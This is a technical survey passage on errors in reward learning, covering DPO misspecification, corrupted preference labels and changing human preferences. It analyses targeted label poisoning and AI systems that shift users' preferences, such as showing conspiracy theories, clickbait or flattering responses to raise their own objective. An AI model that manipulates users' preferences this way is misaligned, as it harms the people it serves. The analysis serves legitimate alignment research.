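Even when the curve is right, a small change in how often the labeler picks the better response can greatly change the inferred gap if the choice is nearly certain, as with the commuter who takes the train on more than 99% of mornings. A gap of 10 implies that the labeler picks the better response 99.995% of the time. If the real share is one percentage point lower, the learner infers a gap of 4.6.

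*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how such errors spread to other comparisons. In its example, people prefer A to C with probability 0.99 and C to B with probability 0.02. One reward model learns 0.9999 for the first probability and another learns 0.9801. By the paper's formula, the first model predicts that people prefer A to B with probability 0.995 (the paper reports 0.96), while the second predicts 0.5.

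If neither the true gap nor the inferred gap exceeds R, an error of δ in the probability changes the inferred gap by at most

(eᴿ + 2 + e⁻ᴿ) · δ

This follows from the slope of the logistic curve. For δ = 0.01, the bound on the reward error is 0.22 when R is 3 and about 220 when R is 10, so it is valid but useful only when no choice is close to certain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a factor of the same order, exp(R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward.

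Comparing responses of similar quality reduces the problem. Suppose four intermediate responses divide the gap of 10 into five gaps of 2. An error of one percentage point in each comparison then changes the inferred total gap by about 0.5.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

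b · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

as the reward for response y and fits it with Bradley-Terry. Here π₀ is the starting model, and b controls how far the new policy π moves away from it. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO and the two-stage method both find the optimal policy if they have unlimited data and their models can represent the true reward and the best policy.

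A real network cannot represent every policy, so DPO cannot represent every reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the representable reward whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. If DPO starts from equal probabilities, it can only represent rewards of α, −α and 0, up to an added constant. When nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit matches the reward gap between them by setting α close to 1. The second response then has the lowest inferred reward, although its true reward is the highest. The STARC distance between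 the true and inferred rewards is 0.87. With b = 10, training lowers the policy's average true reward from 1 to 0.97.

The labelers follow Bradley-Terry perfectly and the data are unlimited, so the error comes from the restricted set of rewards, as it did for the learner that could adjust only the direct train's reward. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, α becomes −0.43 and the policy favors the best response. The distance is still 0.5, which is the smallest any α can give.

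Gopalan and colleagues add variables to DPO's loss so it can represent more rewards. They report that this version matches held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO does.

### Corrupted labels

Some labels are simply wrong, because a labeler clicked carelessly or wanted to mislead the learner. If a share q of the labels for a pair is corrupted, the probability of preferring the first response becomes

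(1 − q) · σ(gap) + q · c

where σ is the logistic curve and c is the share of corrupted labels that favor the first response. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses this formula. It also claims that any corruption raises the number of comparisons needed to rank n items from the order of n log n to the order of n²/q². This claim calls for caution, since the second number grows as the corruption shrinks and so cannot be the cost of tolerating it.

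If the corrupted labels are coin flips, c is one half for every pair. With q = 0.1, the learner infers a reward gap of 0.89 when the true gap is 1, and 2.9 when the true gap is 10. Coin-flip labels therefore have the same effect as a choice curve that is wrong but still rises with the reward gap. Large gaps shrink, but the better response is still chosen more often.

Deliberate corruption can do more damage. If a fraction q = 10% of the labels for every pair always favor the worse response, the learner gets the order wrong whenever the true gap is below log(1/(1 − 2q)) ≈ 0.22, the same threshold as for the commuter with a habit on one morning in ten. Larger gaps keep their order in direct comparisons, but the learner may estimate a gap of 1 as anything from 0.65 to 1.14, depending on which response the corrupted labels favor.

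These limits assume that the corruption affects each pair equally, but an attacker may concentrate it on a few responses. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, an attacker who can change 1% of the labels can change 100. If a response appears in only 80 comparisons, that is enough to make it win or lose all of them. The overall share of corrupted labels therefore bounds the distance between the inferred and true rewards only if every response also appears often enough.

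*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives guarantees under several assumptions about how well the data cover the possible behaviors. The method computes a set of rewards that are plausible despite the corruption, then chooses a policy that does well even under the less favorable ones. The goal is a good policy, so the method does not need to identify the true reward.

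*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) tries to find the bad labels instead. It adds a separate shift to the reward gap in each comparison and assumes that most of these shifts are zero. Without that assumption, the shifts could explain any set of labels under any reward, just as an unrestricted planner can explain any behavior. The assumption is reasonable for occasional slips or a few hostile labelers, but not for a bias that most labelers share.

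## Whether changing preferences count as an error in the behavioral model

Suppose a commuter chooses every morning between train, bus and bicycle, preferring the train in winter and the bicycle by summer. A learner records her choices for a year, assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and infers a single reward. The learner's assumptions are wrong, but the theorems may not cover this kind of error. They assume one true reward R* and a true behavioral model g that turns R* into one policy, whereas the commuter has a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, …, R_T and a policy for each period.

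Getting one policy from the sequence is easy. A learner that ignores dates sees only how often she took each action in each state, and these pooled frequencies form a policy. With a single state and T periods of equal length, it is the average of her policies:

π̄(a) = (1/T) Σ πₜ(a)

With several states, each period counts toward the data on a state in proportion to how often the person visited that state during the period. For example, a commuter reaches the interchange only on mornings when she takes the connecting train, so the data on the interchange come mostly from the periods when she liked that train best.

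### Choosing the target reward

It is harder to choose the target reward R*, from which we measure the learner's error. An assistant that books tomorrow's journey should probably aim for the latest reward, while a transport planner who wants to describe the whole year may prefer an average. The earliest reward matters when people make commitments. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that request and order fast food.

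The choice of which reward to measure error against can matter more than any mistake in the inference. By the triangle inequality, the inferred reward is at least half of d(R₁, R_T) away from at least one of the first reward, R₁, and the latest, R_T. If the commuter's preferences reverse completely, no learner can infer a reward that is closer than 0.5 to both.

Averaging rewards across seasons also requires a common unit. Suppose the winter rewards for train, bus and bicycle are 3, 0 and 0, and the summer rewards are 0, 0 and 3. Train and bicycle then tie in the average. Doubling the summer rewards puts the bicycle ahead, although the ordering of policies within each season is unchanged. A learner could put the two seasons on one scale if β were known to be constant, but behavior alone can't establish that, because a commuter who chooses more carefully in summer behaves just like one who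 cares more.

Carroll and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot settle the choice. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want to see but would want to see once he believed them. In another, an AI trainer can nudge a tired Diana to exercise, which she dislikes at the time but endorses once she has energy. The two examples have identical states, actions, transitions and rewards. Many people would favor Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones, so no rule based only on the formal problem can match their judgment in both cases.

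Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover a deeper reward that stays fixed while moods and opinions change, even if such a reward exists. They define a person's reward at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would output for that person at that moment. Under this definition, hunger, false beliefs and passing moods count as changes of reward whenever the method cannot separate them from wants, so almost everyone's preferences change.

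### When the target determines the whole path

Suppose a fixed rule turns the chosen target R into the complete sequence of rewards. For example, everyone's reward for cycling might rise by the same amount in spring. We can then define g(R) as the average of the policies for the rewards in that sequence. This is an ordinary function from rewards to policies, so the theorems apply unchanged. In the test for ε-robustness, the moved reward t(R), which must stay within ε of R, is the reward that the learner infers from the pooled choices. Changing preferences are then an error in the behavioral model in the same sense as a habit is.

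Changes in preferences do little harm if the person's wants grow or fade but keep their proportions, so that Rₜ = cₜR with every cₜ positive. The policy ordering then never changes, so it does not matter which target we choose. If she plans each day as if her current wants were permanent, she always takes the best actions in each state most often, and they remain the most frequent after pooling. By Skalse and Abate's result, the change is therefore harmless for a learner that needs only the optimal policies. Such a learner may still get the rest of the ordering wrong, because an average of Boltzmann policies with different values of β is generally not the Boltzmann policy for R at any β.

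The uniform spring bonus for cycling fails the test for the same reason that a fixed habit does. Under the first reward, which is the target, a commuter might like the train and bus equally and slightly prefer both to the bicycle. If the bonus is large enough, the pooled data favor the bicycle, with train and bus still tied. The inferred reward is then exactly opposite to the target, at a distance of 1.

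A rule that determines people's later rewards from their earlier ones may also be impossible to reverse. For example, if people with very different tastes all come to love the train after moving to a town with an excellent railway, we can't infer their first rewards from their latest ones. If the target R* is the latest reward, the same R* can then lead to several different pooled policies.

### When one target allows many paths

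Skalse and Abate discuss this possibility in an appendix to their longer paper, though their concern is ties between optimal policies. Let G(R) be a set of policies instead of a single one. A behavioral model g *implements* G if it picks a member of G(R) for every R. The learner's model f is robust to G if it is robust to every g that implements G. In that case, we don't need to know how the person breaks ties.

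For changing preferences, let G(R) contain the pooled policy of every allowed path with target R. Robustness to G is then a worst-case requirement over paths, because for any reward R and any policy in G(R), some g that implements G maps R to that policy. If preferences are allowed to stay constant, f itself implements G, which violates the condition that f and g differ. We therefore have to exclude f, but this affects nothing else.

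If nothing restricts the paths, no useful guarantee is possible. Suppose the target is the latest reward R, under which some options are better than others, and the number of periods T is at least the number of options. We can find earlier rewards that make the learner infer −cR for some small positive c, which is the exact opposite of the target. The pooled policy must equal f(−cR), so in every earlier period the person must follow

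( T·f(−cR) − f(R) ) / (T − 1)

These numbers add up to 1, and they are all positive when c is small. In that case f(−cR) gives every option nearly the same probability, so T times that probability is close to 1 or larger, while f(R) gives each option a probability below 1. The formula therefore defines a policy that gives every option a positive probability, and some reward produces that policy under the Boltzmann model. With three ways to get to work, three periods are enough. The Boltzmann model is then not robust for any ε below 1.

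A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how preferences change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound with such a limit for people who are still learning what they like. Its target is the reward that a person's estimates approach, and it holds whenever the total error of those estimates grows more slowly than the number of observations. A commuter who switches to cycling once and then cycles for years meets this condition with the latest reward as the target, because data from before the switch become a shrinking share of the record. Someone whose tastes never settle does not meet it. For environments with several states, they apply the same formula to the counts in each state. The observer then recovers the values of actions rather than the rewards, and the bound gives less weight to states that the person rarely visits.

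### When time becomes part of the state

We can also avoid choosing between the rewards by adding the date to the state. "Home in January" and "home in June" become different states, and a single fixed true reward covers both. The commuter then has one policy and may be perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

However, her learner considers only rewards that ignore the date. Skalse and Abate allow a restricted set of rewards, but they assume it contains both the true reward and the inferred reward. Here the true reward lies outside the set, so the theorems do not cover this case. The mistake is in the reward class, as it was when direct preference optimization could not represent the true reward.

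Changing the set of permitted rewards does not solve this. If we add dated rewards, the definitions describe a different learner, one that may infer that the commuter wants different things in different months. If we leave them out and the commuter's policy depends on the date, no permitted reward can produce that policy, so the learner's model does not contain the observed behavior. Dropping the dates and pooling the choices gives us a problem that the theorems cover, but then we have to choose a target again.

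Carroll and colleagues make a related objection to putting a person's current preferences into the state. Such a model is naturally read as judging each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is itself a choice of target and easy to make without noticing. They also prove that an ordinary fixed reward can represent any way of scoring complete histories, if the state includes the whole history and the score is given as the reward at the end. Because this holds for every way of scoring, it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

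### People who foresee the change

Foreseeing a change in preferences can greatly affect what people choose today, but only if today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Suppose a commuter can buy a three-month rail pass in January for 4. In January she values each month of train travel at 2, but from February she will want to cycle, and the pass will be worth nothing to her. Her rewards change in the same way whether or not she foresees it. If she doesn't, she values the pass at 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 and, with β = 1, buys it 88% of the time. If she does, she values it at 2 − 4 = −2 and buys it 12% of the time.

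A fixed reward on dated states describes the commuter who knows. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study people of this kind. They use the maximum causal entropy model with a reward rₜ that varies over time, so its soft values now carry a date:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + γE[ log Σ exp(Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)) ]

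Tomorrow's value Qₜ₊₁ already contains tomorrow's reward, so the person plans with the preferences she will have later. Someone who does not foresee the change would use today's reward at every future step. A learner that let rewards change over time but used the formula above would still infer her rewards incorrectly, this time because its behavioral model is wrong.

Alice foresees that she will want fast food, but she judges the future meal by what she wants now. The formula cannot describe her, since it scores every future meal by the reward in force when she eats it. A person who planned as the formula assumes would think it pointless or even harmful to ask to be refused fast food later. So a learner has to know how people treat their future preferences, as well as how those preferences change. Naïve, sophisticated and resolute hyperbolic discounters differ in a similar way, except that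 their rewards stay the same and only the weight they give to delay changes.

### Why pooled frequencies never reveal a change

If the reward can be any function, wrongly assuming constant preferences never causes a bad fit. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action with positive probability in every period, so the policy pooled across periods does too. The logarithmic formula at the start gives a fixed reward that fits any such policy perfectly.

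The maximum causal entropy model has the same problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy π̄ that gives all actions positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward on states and actions makes π̄ optimal with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = α log π̄(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

The first term alone produces π̄, and the other two are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. Since v is arbitrary, infinitely many people with constant preferences could have produced the same pooled data.

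Suppose the commuter takes the train on 80% of mornings, the bus on 10% and the bicycle on 10% in the first half of the year, and the train and bicycle shares swap in the second half. Over the whole year, the shares are 45% train, 10% bus and 45% bicycle. With β = 1, a commuter whose preferences stayed the same all year would produce the same yearly shares if the train and bicycle had equal rewards, each higher than the bus's by log 4.5, or about 1.5.

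The order of the choices would distinguish the two commuters. On the morning after a bicycle ride, the steady one has a 45% chance of cycling, as on any other day. The changing one has a chance of about 72%, since the ride was probably in the second half of the year. But the order would show only that her behavior changed, because a new bicycle lane, more careful choices or better knowledge of the routes could produce the same pattern as a change in her preferences. If her preferences changed at random every morning, independently of the day before, the order would look like that of someone with a fixed policy.

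A change in preferences can sometimes show up in comparisons even when they are undated. Suppose a labeler gives three responses A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0 in half of the comparisons, and has no preference in the other half. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for both A over B and B over C. Under Bradley-Terry, they should then be 1.60 for A over C, but they are 1.05. The triangle-curl measures this kind of inconsistency. The inconsistency doesn't identify the cause, because a labeler with constant preferences can also produce it if their choice curve differs from the Bradley-Terry curve.

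A learner that knows the person's policy at every date can infer more, but Shehab and colleagues note that infinitely many sequences of rewards still fit, given by a formula like the one above with a separate function v for each date. They select a sequence in which the reward switches the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the end of the period and extends a constant reward backward for as long as that reward can explain the choices, then begins a new one. They prove that this minimizes the number of switches and takes polynomial time.

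The algorithm extends each constant stretch as far back as possible, so it dates each switch, counting back from the last, as early as the data permit, and the real switches may have come later. The method also needs the probability of each action at each date, but a person lives through a given year only once. A learner could estimate these probabilities from many repetitions of a short task, or from many people whose preferences change on the same schedule.

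### When the learner changes the person

So far the person's preferences have changed for reasons that have nothing to do with the learner. Recommendation systems and chatbots act on what they infer, and their actions can change what people want. The true behavioral model g then depends on the system's policy σ, which in turn depends on the inferred reward. In place of f(R_H) = g(R*), we get an equation with R_H on both sides:

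f(R_H) = g_σ(R*), where σ is the policy the system adopts after inferring R_H

Such an equation can have several solutions. Suppose a commuter initially values the train 0.5 more than the bicycle, and an app recommends whichever option it infers she values more. Recommending an option raises its reward by 1 while the recommendation lasts. If the app starts by recommending the train, she prefers the train by 1.5, and the app correctly infers this and keeps recommending it. If the app starts with the bicycle, she prefers the bicycle by 0.5, and the app again infers this correctly and keeps recommending it. In the second case, the inferred reward is at a distance of 1 from her initial reward and 0 from her latest one. An error of zero relative to the latest reward may therefore mean only that the app has made her want what it recommends.

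For any fixed σ, g_σ is an ordinary behavioral model, so the theorems apply to it. We don't know which policy the system will end up with, so the learner's model has to be robust for every σ the system might adopt. This is the same worst-case requirement as with many paths, except that the system now helps select the path.

Carroll and colleagues formalize such problems with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, with a reward R_θ for each value of θ. The machine's actions affect both the next state and the next θ. A policy *influences* the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of θ, compared with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

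In Bob's case, the original Bob assigns −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. After exposure, he assigns 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone, although leaving him alone would return him to his original state. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, they recommend the following:

| Objective | How it judges each step | Best plan for Bob |
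|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the reward he has at that step | Expose him every time (100, against 30 for doing nothing) |
| Final reward | By the last reward he has | Expose him every time (300 against 30) |
| Initial reward | By his first reward | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts | By the reward he would have had without the system | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | By the reward he has at that step, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone |
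| Myopic | By his current reward, one step ahead | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | By a reward that the designer selects | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | By every reward he could have; none may rate the plan below doing nothing | Leave him alone |

Most of these objectives seem to give the right answer, but by the same calculation, the trainer should never nudge Diana. Some also fail in other examples. Optimizing the initial reward would keep exposing Bob to the theories if he already believed them when he first used the system. It can even push people away from their initial preferences. Derek, an aspiring poet, does not pursue his ambition until an assistant optimizing his initial reward motivates him to, and he then hates the life he has chosen. A myopic system may show clickbait because it raises engagement now, although it destroys the user's trust later.

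Changing the planning horizon is not a reliable remedy either. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for the real-time objective with two possible rewards, deterministic transitions and irreversible changes. If the person's long-run average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the gain accumulates at every step. Short horizons rule out sacrificing reward now to change the person for later gain, but they also leave out delayed harms, such as those of clickbait.

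The paper matches these objectives to current practice, with some simplification. Maximizing total engagement in recommendation systems resembles the real-time objective, because users click on what they want at the time. Standard training on human comparisons is closer to the final objective, because labelers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Learning a reward model once and then optimizing it over long interactions resembles the initial objective.

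This analysis assumes that the designer knows every reward and how each one changes. To learn them, Carroll and colleagues suggest grouping people by cognitive state, running reward learning separately on each group, and estimating the transitions between states from longer records. This works only if the learner can observe the cognitive state and people in the same state want the same things. Within each group, a wrong behavioral model would still cause the same errors as for a person with constant preferences.

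*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total, relative to a baseline that depends on the setting. For an educational system, the baseline might be the effect of a human tutor. Such limits reduce the set of preference paths that a learner has to allow for. If a recommendation could raise a reward by only 0.1 instead of 1, the app could reverse a commuter's preference only if it was initially weaker than 0.1. But a limit on the system's influence does not restrict changes that would have happened anyway. Enforcing the limit also requires measuring how far preferences have moved, and measurements based on behavior depend on a behavioral model too.

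## How far a change in preferences moves the inferred reward

A single repeated choice is enough to show how much error pooled data can cause in the inferred rewards. In most of the examples below, a commuter chooses every morning between train, bus and bicycle. She is always Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The learner uses this correct choice model but wrongly assumes that her rewards never change. It has unlimited data, so any error comes from the change alone. The examples and short proofs are original calculations, not published results.

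### A complete reversal

Suppose her rewards for train, bus and bicycle are 2, 1 and 0 in the first half of the year and 0, 1 and 2 in the second.

| Period | Train | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Second half | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Whole year | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |

The learner infers that the train and the bicycle are equally good and that the bus is worse than both by log(0.378/0.245), or about 0.43, even though she never ranked the bus last.

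This happens because choice shares are proportional to exponentials of rewards, and pooling averages the exponentials. The average of e² and e⁰ is 4.2, while the bus stays at e¹, or 2.7. So an option she loves for half the year and avoids for the other half is chosen more often than one she always likes moderately.

With the mean subtracted, the inferred reward is 0.14, −0.29 and 0.14. It is orthogonal to the rewards of both periods, so its STARC distance from each is about 0.71. Her two rewards average 1, 1 and 1, which represents indifference, so the inferred reward's distance from the average is 0.5.

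Pooling can fail even when the target is the average reward. If the bus is worth 1.2 all year instead of 1, it has the highest average reward, but the learner still ranks it last, with train and bicycle tied above it. The inferred reward is then the exact opposite of the average, at a distance of 1. The same is true for any bus reward between 1 and 1.43.

If the latest reward is the target, much depends on when the change happened. Here are the results for the original reversal:

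| Share of the data from before the change | Inferred ranking | Distance from the latest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bicycle, bus, train | 0.08 |
| 25% | Bicycle, bus, train | 0.23 |
| 50% | Bicycle and train tied, then bus | 0.71 |
| 75% | Train, bus, bicycle | 0.97 |
| 90% | Train, bus, bicycle | 0.997 |

The learner ranks the bus last whenever the old data make up between 27% and 73% of the record. To get within 0.1 of her latest reward, it needs more than seven years of new choices for every year of old ones. Discarding old data instead would increase sampling error. With only the last 90 mornings, the learner's estimate of the gap between bicycle and bus would typically be off by about 0.25.

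### Which preferences survive pooling

In any one period, the ratio between the shares of two options a and b is the exponential of the gap between their rewards. The ratio in the pooled data is

π̄(a)/π̄(b) = Σ πₜ(a) / Σ πₜ(b)

A ratio of sums like this lies between the smallest and largest of the separate ratios πₜ(a)/πₜ(b). Taking logarithms shows that the inferred gap between two options lies between the smallest and largest gap she had in any period. If she prefers the train to the bus all year, the learner infers that preference, however much its strength varies. If the gap never changes, the learner recovers it exactly, whatever happens to the other options. The reversal is so damaging because it changes the order of all three pairs.

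If only the intensity of her preferences changes, her rewards for the train, bus and bicycle might be 2, 1 and 0 in the first half of the year and triple to 6, 3 and 0 in the second. The pooled shares are then 80.8%, 14.6% and 4.6%, and the learner infers rewards of 2.86, 1.15 and 0. The inferred ranking is correct, and the distance from the true reward is about 0.06. But the bus should lie exactly halfway between the other two, and the learner places it closer to the bicycle. The inferred rewards therefore rank a coin toss between train and bicycle above the bus, although she is indifferent between them.

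No single β produces the pooled shares from rewards in the proportions 2, 1 and 0, so this small error is not one of those that Skalse and Abate proved leave the ordering of all policies unchanged.

The error can also be much larger. Suppose she barely cares which option she takes for half the year, with rewards of 0.01, 0.009 and 0, and cares ten thousand times as much for the other half, with rewards of 100, 90 and 0. In the first half she picks almost at random, and in the second she takes the train nearly every day. In the pooled data, bus and bicycle look almost equally bad, although the bus is nearly as good as the train. The distance is 0.46. With three options it cannot reach 0.5. Once we subtract the mean, all rewards lie in a plane, and those with the same strict ranking fill a wedge of 60 degrees. Two directions inside the wedge are therefore less than 60 degrees apart, and the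 distance is the sine of half that angle, which is less than 0.5.

A weaker condition requires only that the best option stay the same. Suppose her rewards change from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 0 and 1, so that the bus and bicycle swap places below the train. The learner infers 1.38, 0 and 0, which correctly ranks the train first but treats the other two as equal. This inferred reward is at a distance of 0.26 from her latest reward. When two rewards over three options share a unique best option, they are always less than 0.87 apart.

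The guarantee about the best option extends to environments with many states. Suppose the same actions are optimal in a state s throughout, and she plans every day as if her current wants were permanent. Let a* be one of the optimal actions, a any other action, and wₜ(s) the share of the data on s that comes from period t. Then

π̄(a* | s) − π̄(a | s) = Σ wₜ(s) [ πₜ(a* | s) − πₜ(a | s) ] > 0

because every term in brackets is positive. The optimal actions tie with one another in every period, so they also tie in the pooled data. They therefore remain the most frequent actions, and if this holds in every state, Skalse and Abate's theorem on optimal policies applies: the inferred reward has exactly the right optimal policies. The weights wₜ(s) do not matter, so it is harmless that she visits some states more often in one season than in another.

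"Optimal" here refers to the whole plan, so a change of reward in one place can break the condition in another. Take the original commuter environment, with its direct train, connecting train and interchange, and suppose that halfway through the year the reward for waiting for the next train falls to −20, the same as for the bus. The rewards for leaving home stay the same, but the value of the connecting train falls from 6.2 to 4.4, so the direct train, worth 5, is now better. The commuter takes the connecting train on 77% of mornings before the change and 35% after it. The pooled share is 56%, so the learner still recommends the connecting train.

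### Slow drift

Preferences may also change gradually. Suppose the train's reward stays at 2 and the bus's at 1, while the bicycle's rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 over the year as the commuter comes to enjoy cycling. The learner infers rewards of 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0.81 for the bicycle. The inferred gap between train and bus is exactly right because the true gap never changed. The bicycle's inferred reward is slightly above its average over the year, 0.75, again because pooling averages exponentials.

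For the last third of the year she prefers the bicycle to the bus, but the learner ranks the bus higher. Its inferred reward is 0.33 away from her latest reward, 0.19 from her first and only 0.02 from her average. An exponential is nearly a straight line over a short range, so the pooled data describe her average reward well when the changes are modest. The learner's main mistake is then to treat that average as her current reward.

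The rule about gaps gives a guarantee for small drift. If no gap between two options ever differs from the target's gap by more than x, then no inferred gap does either. With three options, the canonical forms of the inferred reward and the target then differ by at most √(2/3) · x, or about 0.82x, in Euclidean length. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a difference of up to L · sin(2 arcsin ε) keeps the inferred reward within ε, where L is the length of the target's canonical reward. For ε = 0.1 this gives

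x ≤ 0.24 L

If the gaps always stay that close to the target's, the learner infers a reward within 0.1 of the target. If this holds for every reward a person might have, the Boltzmann model is 0.1-robust to the drift. The permitted drift is proportional to L, so it approaches zero as a person nears indifference.

For her latest reward of 2, 1 and 1.5, L is 0.71, and the rule allows the bicycle's reward to have started at most 0.17 lower. This limit is cautious. If the bicycle's reward rises steadily by 0.35, from 1.15 to 1.5, the distance is still 0.098, because the inferred gap falls near the middle of its range instead of at the far end.

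### The linear bound with an average over periods

The bound that Hong and colleagues proved does not require the person to have a fixed reward. It limits the squared error in the reward by 2/c times the divergence between actual and predicted behavior, and the actual behavior can be a pooled policy. Write q for the policy that the model predicts under the target reward. The pooled policy π̄ then satisfies

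(1/T) Σ D(πₜ ‖ q) = D(π̄ ‖ q) + (1/T) Σ D(πₜ ‖ π̄)

To check this, expand the logarithms: the terms with log π̄ cancel. The last sum cannot be negative, so the divergence of the pooled policy from q is at most the average divergence of the separate periods. (This is the convexity of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Therefore

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (1/T) Σ D(πₜ ‖ q)

The same bound holds with several states if we weight each period's divergence in a state in proportion to the amount of data from that period in that state.

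If her rewards never differ from the target's by more than x, the squared error is at most x²/c. The error therefore grows at most in proportion to the drift, as it does with other small biases.

To apply the bound to three free rewards, we have to fix the additive constant that choices don't determine, for example by subtracting the mean. Otherwise the curvature is zero in one direction, which makes c zero. The table gives the bound for three kinds of change, with the latest reward as the target. In the third, the commuter's rewards are 0, 1 and 2 all year except for one early week, when they are 2, 1 and 0.

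| Change | Actual squared error | Bound from the pooled policy | Bound from the average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal halfway through the year | 2.1 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Bicycle rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Reversal for one week | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.37 |

In the reversal, the model's predictions fit the second half perfectly and the first half has a divergence of 1.15, so the average is 0.575. The pooled policy's divergence is 0.328, because the two halves partly offset each other. The difference between the two bounds is largest for the single bad week. The average divergence grows in proportion to the length of such an episode, while the pooled policy's divergence grows roughly with the square of that length.

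The pooled version of the bound is always at least as tight as the averaged version, so it is the better choice for anyone who can see the pooled choices and knows the target. The averaged version is for planning ahead, when we can say how far preferences are likely to stray in each period but not in which direction.

Both versions depend heavily on c. The proof needs the curvature only between the inferred reward and the target. For the reversal, the smallest curvature in that range is 0.119, at the target. Hong and colleagues, however, use one c in their theorem for all rewards that the learner considers possible. If these include a reward with values as far apart as 0, 3 and 6, c is at most 0.0035, and the pooled bound for the reversal rises from 5.5 to at least 188.

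The term (1/T) Σ D(πₜ ‖ π̄) is the average log-likelihood per choice that a model gains by using each period's policy instead of the best single policy for all periods. For the reversal, it is 0.25 nats (0.36 bits). A learner can estimate this gain without knowing the target by comparing models with and without dates on new data.

### How large are real changes?

Some of the most detailed estimates of changing rewards come from studies of mice. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analyzed recordings of mice moving freely in the dark through a labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink at a port at the end of one path, while another ten were not thirsty and had no port.

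Ashwood and colleagues describe the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few maps, each assigning a fixed reward to every location. The weights may change from second to second, but the method favors slow changes. As an alternative to counting switches, Shehab and colleagues suggest a similar restriction, in which rewards at different dates share a small set of features. Without such a restriction, each location would have a separate unknown reward at every second, which is far too many to infer.

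Two reward maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at the entrance, which was also their home. The port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, but home became the most rewarding after about six seconds. The mice that were not thirsty explored at first and then also increasingly favored home. In both groups, a model with changing rewards predicted held-out trips much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward.

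For a rough idea of the size of this change, suppose a mouse makes a single choice among 127 destinations, and each map rewards a different destination and no others. The STARC distance between the two maps is then 0.71, so no fixed reward can be within 0.35 of both. This estimate ignores the route through the maze and the small rewards elsewhere, but by this measure what a mouse wants can change substantially within one short trip.

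Some of the advantage in prediction may not come from changing preferences, because the fixed rewards in the comparison depended only on location, and such rewards cannot reproduce every pooled policy. Ashwood and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar trips per group, so the six seconds apply to a typical trip of one kind. Their formula also assumes that the mouse plans as if its current reward would last, although the mouse may foresee its fatigue.

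An incomplete description of the state can also make the reward seem to change. The port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this with a model in which the mouse switches between several fixed rewards, each of which may depend on the previous location as well as the current one.

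They fitted the model to longer recordings of the thirsty mice, 238 stretches of 500 steps, and found three modes: seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring mode, the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.7 for reaching the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving it. Predictions on held-out data improved when the reward could depend on the mouse's previous location, and also when the chance of switching modes could depend on its current location. A simpler model would therefore count some behavior as a change in wants when the mouse has a stable want that depends on where it has just been. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also finds a switch in these mice, from a "thirsty" policy to a "tired" one. All three studies use the same animals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate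 experiments would be.

Ke and colleagues also ran a simulation with known true rewards. An agent on a five-by-five grid alternated between a reward for water and a reward for being home, and the water reward depended on the agent's previous position. Only the full model recovered the rewards accurately. A method that assumed a single reward predicted held-out behavior worse than all four versions of the switching model.

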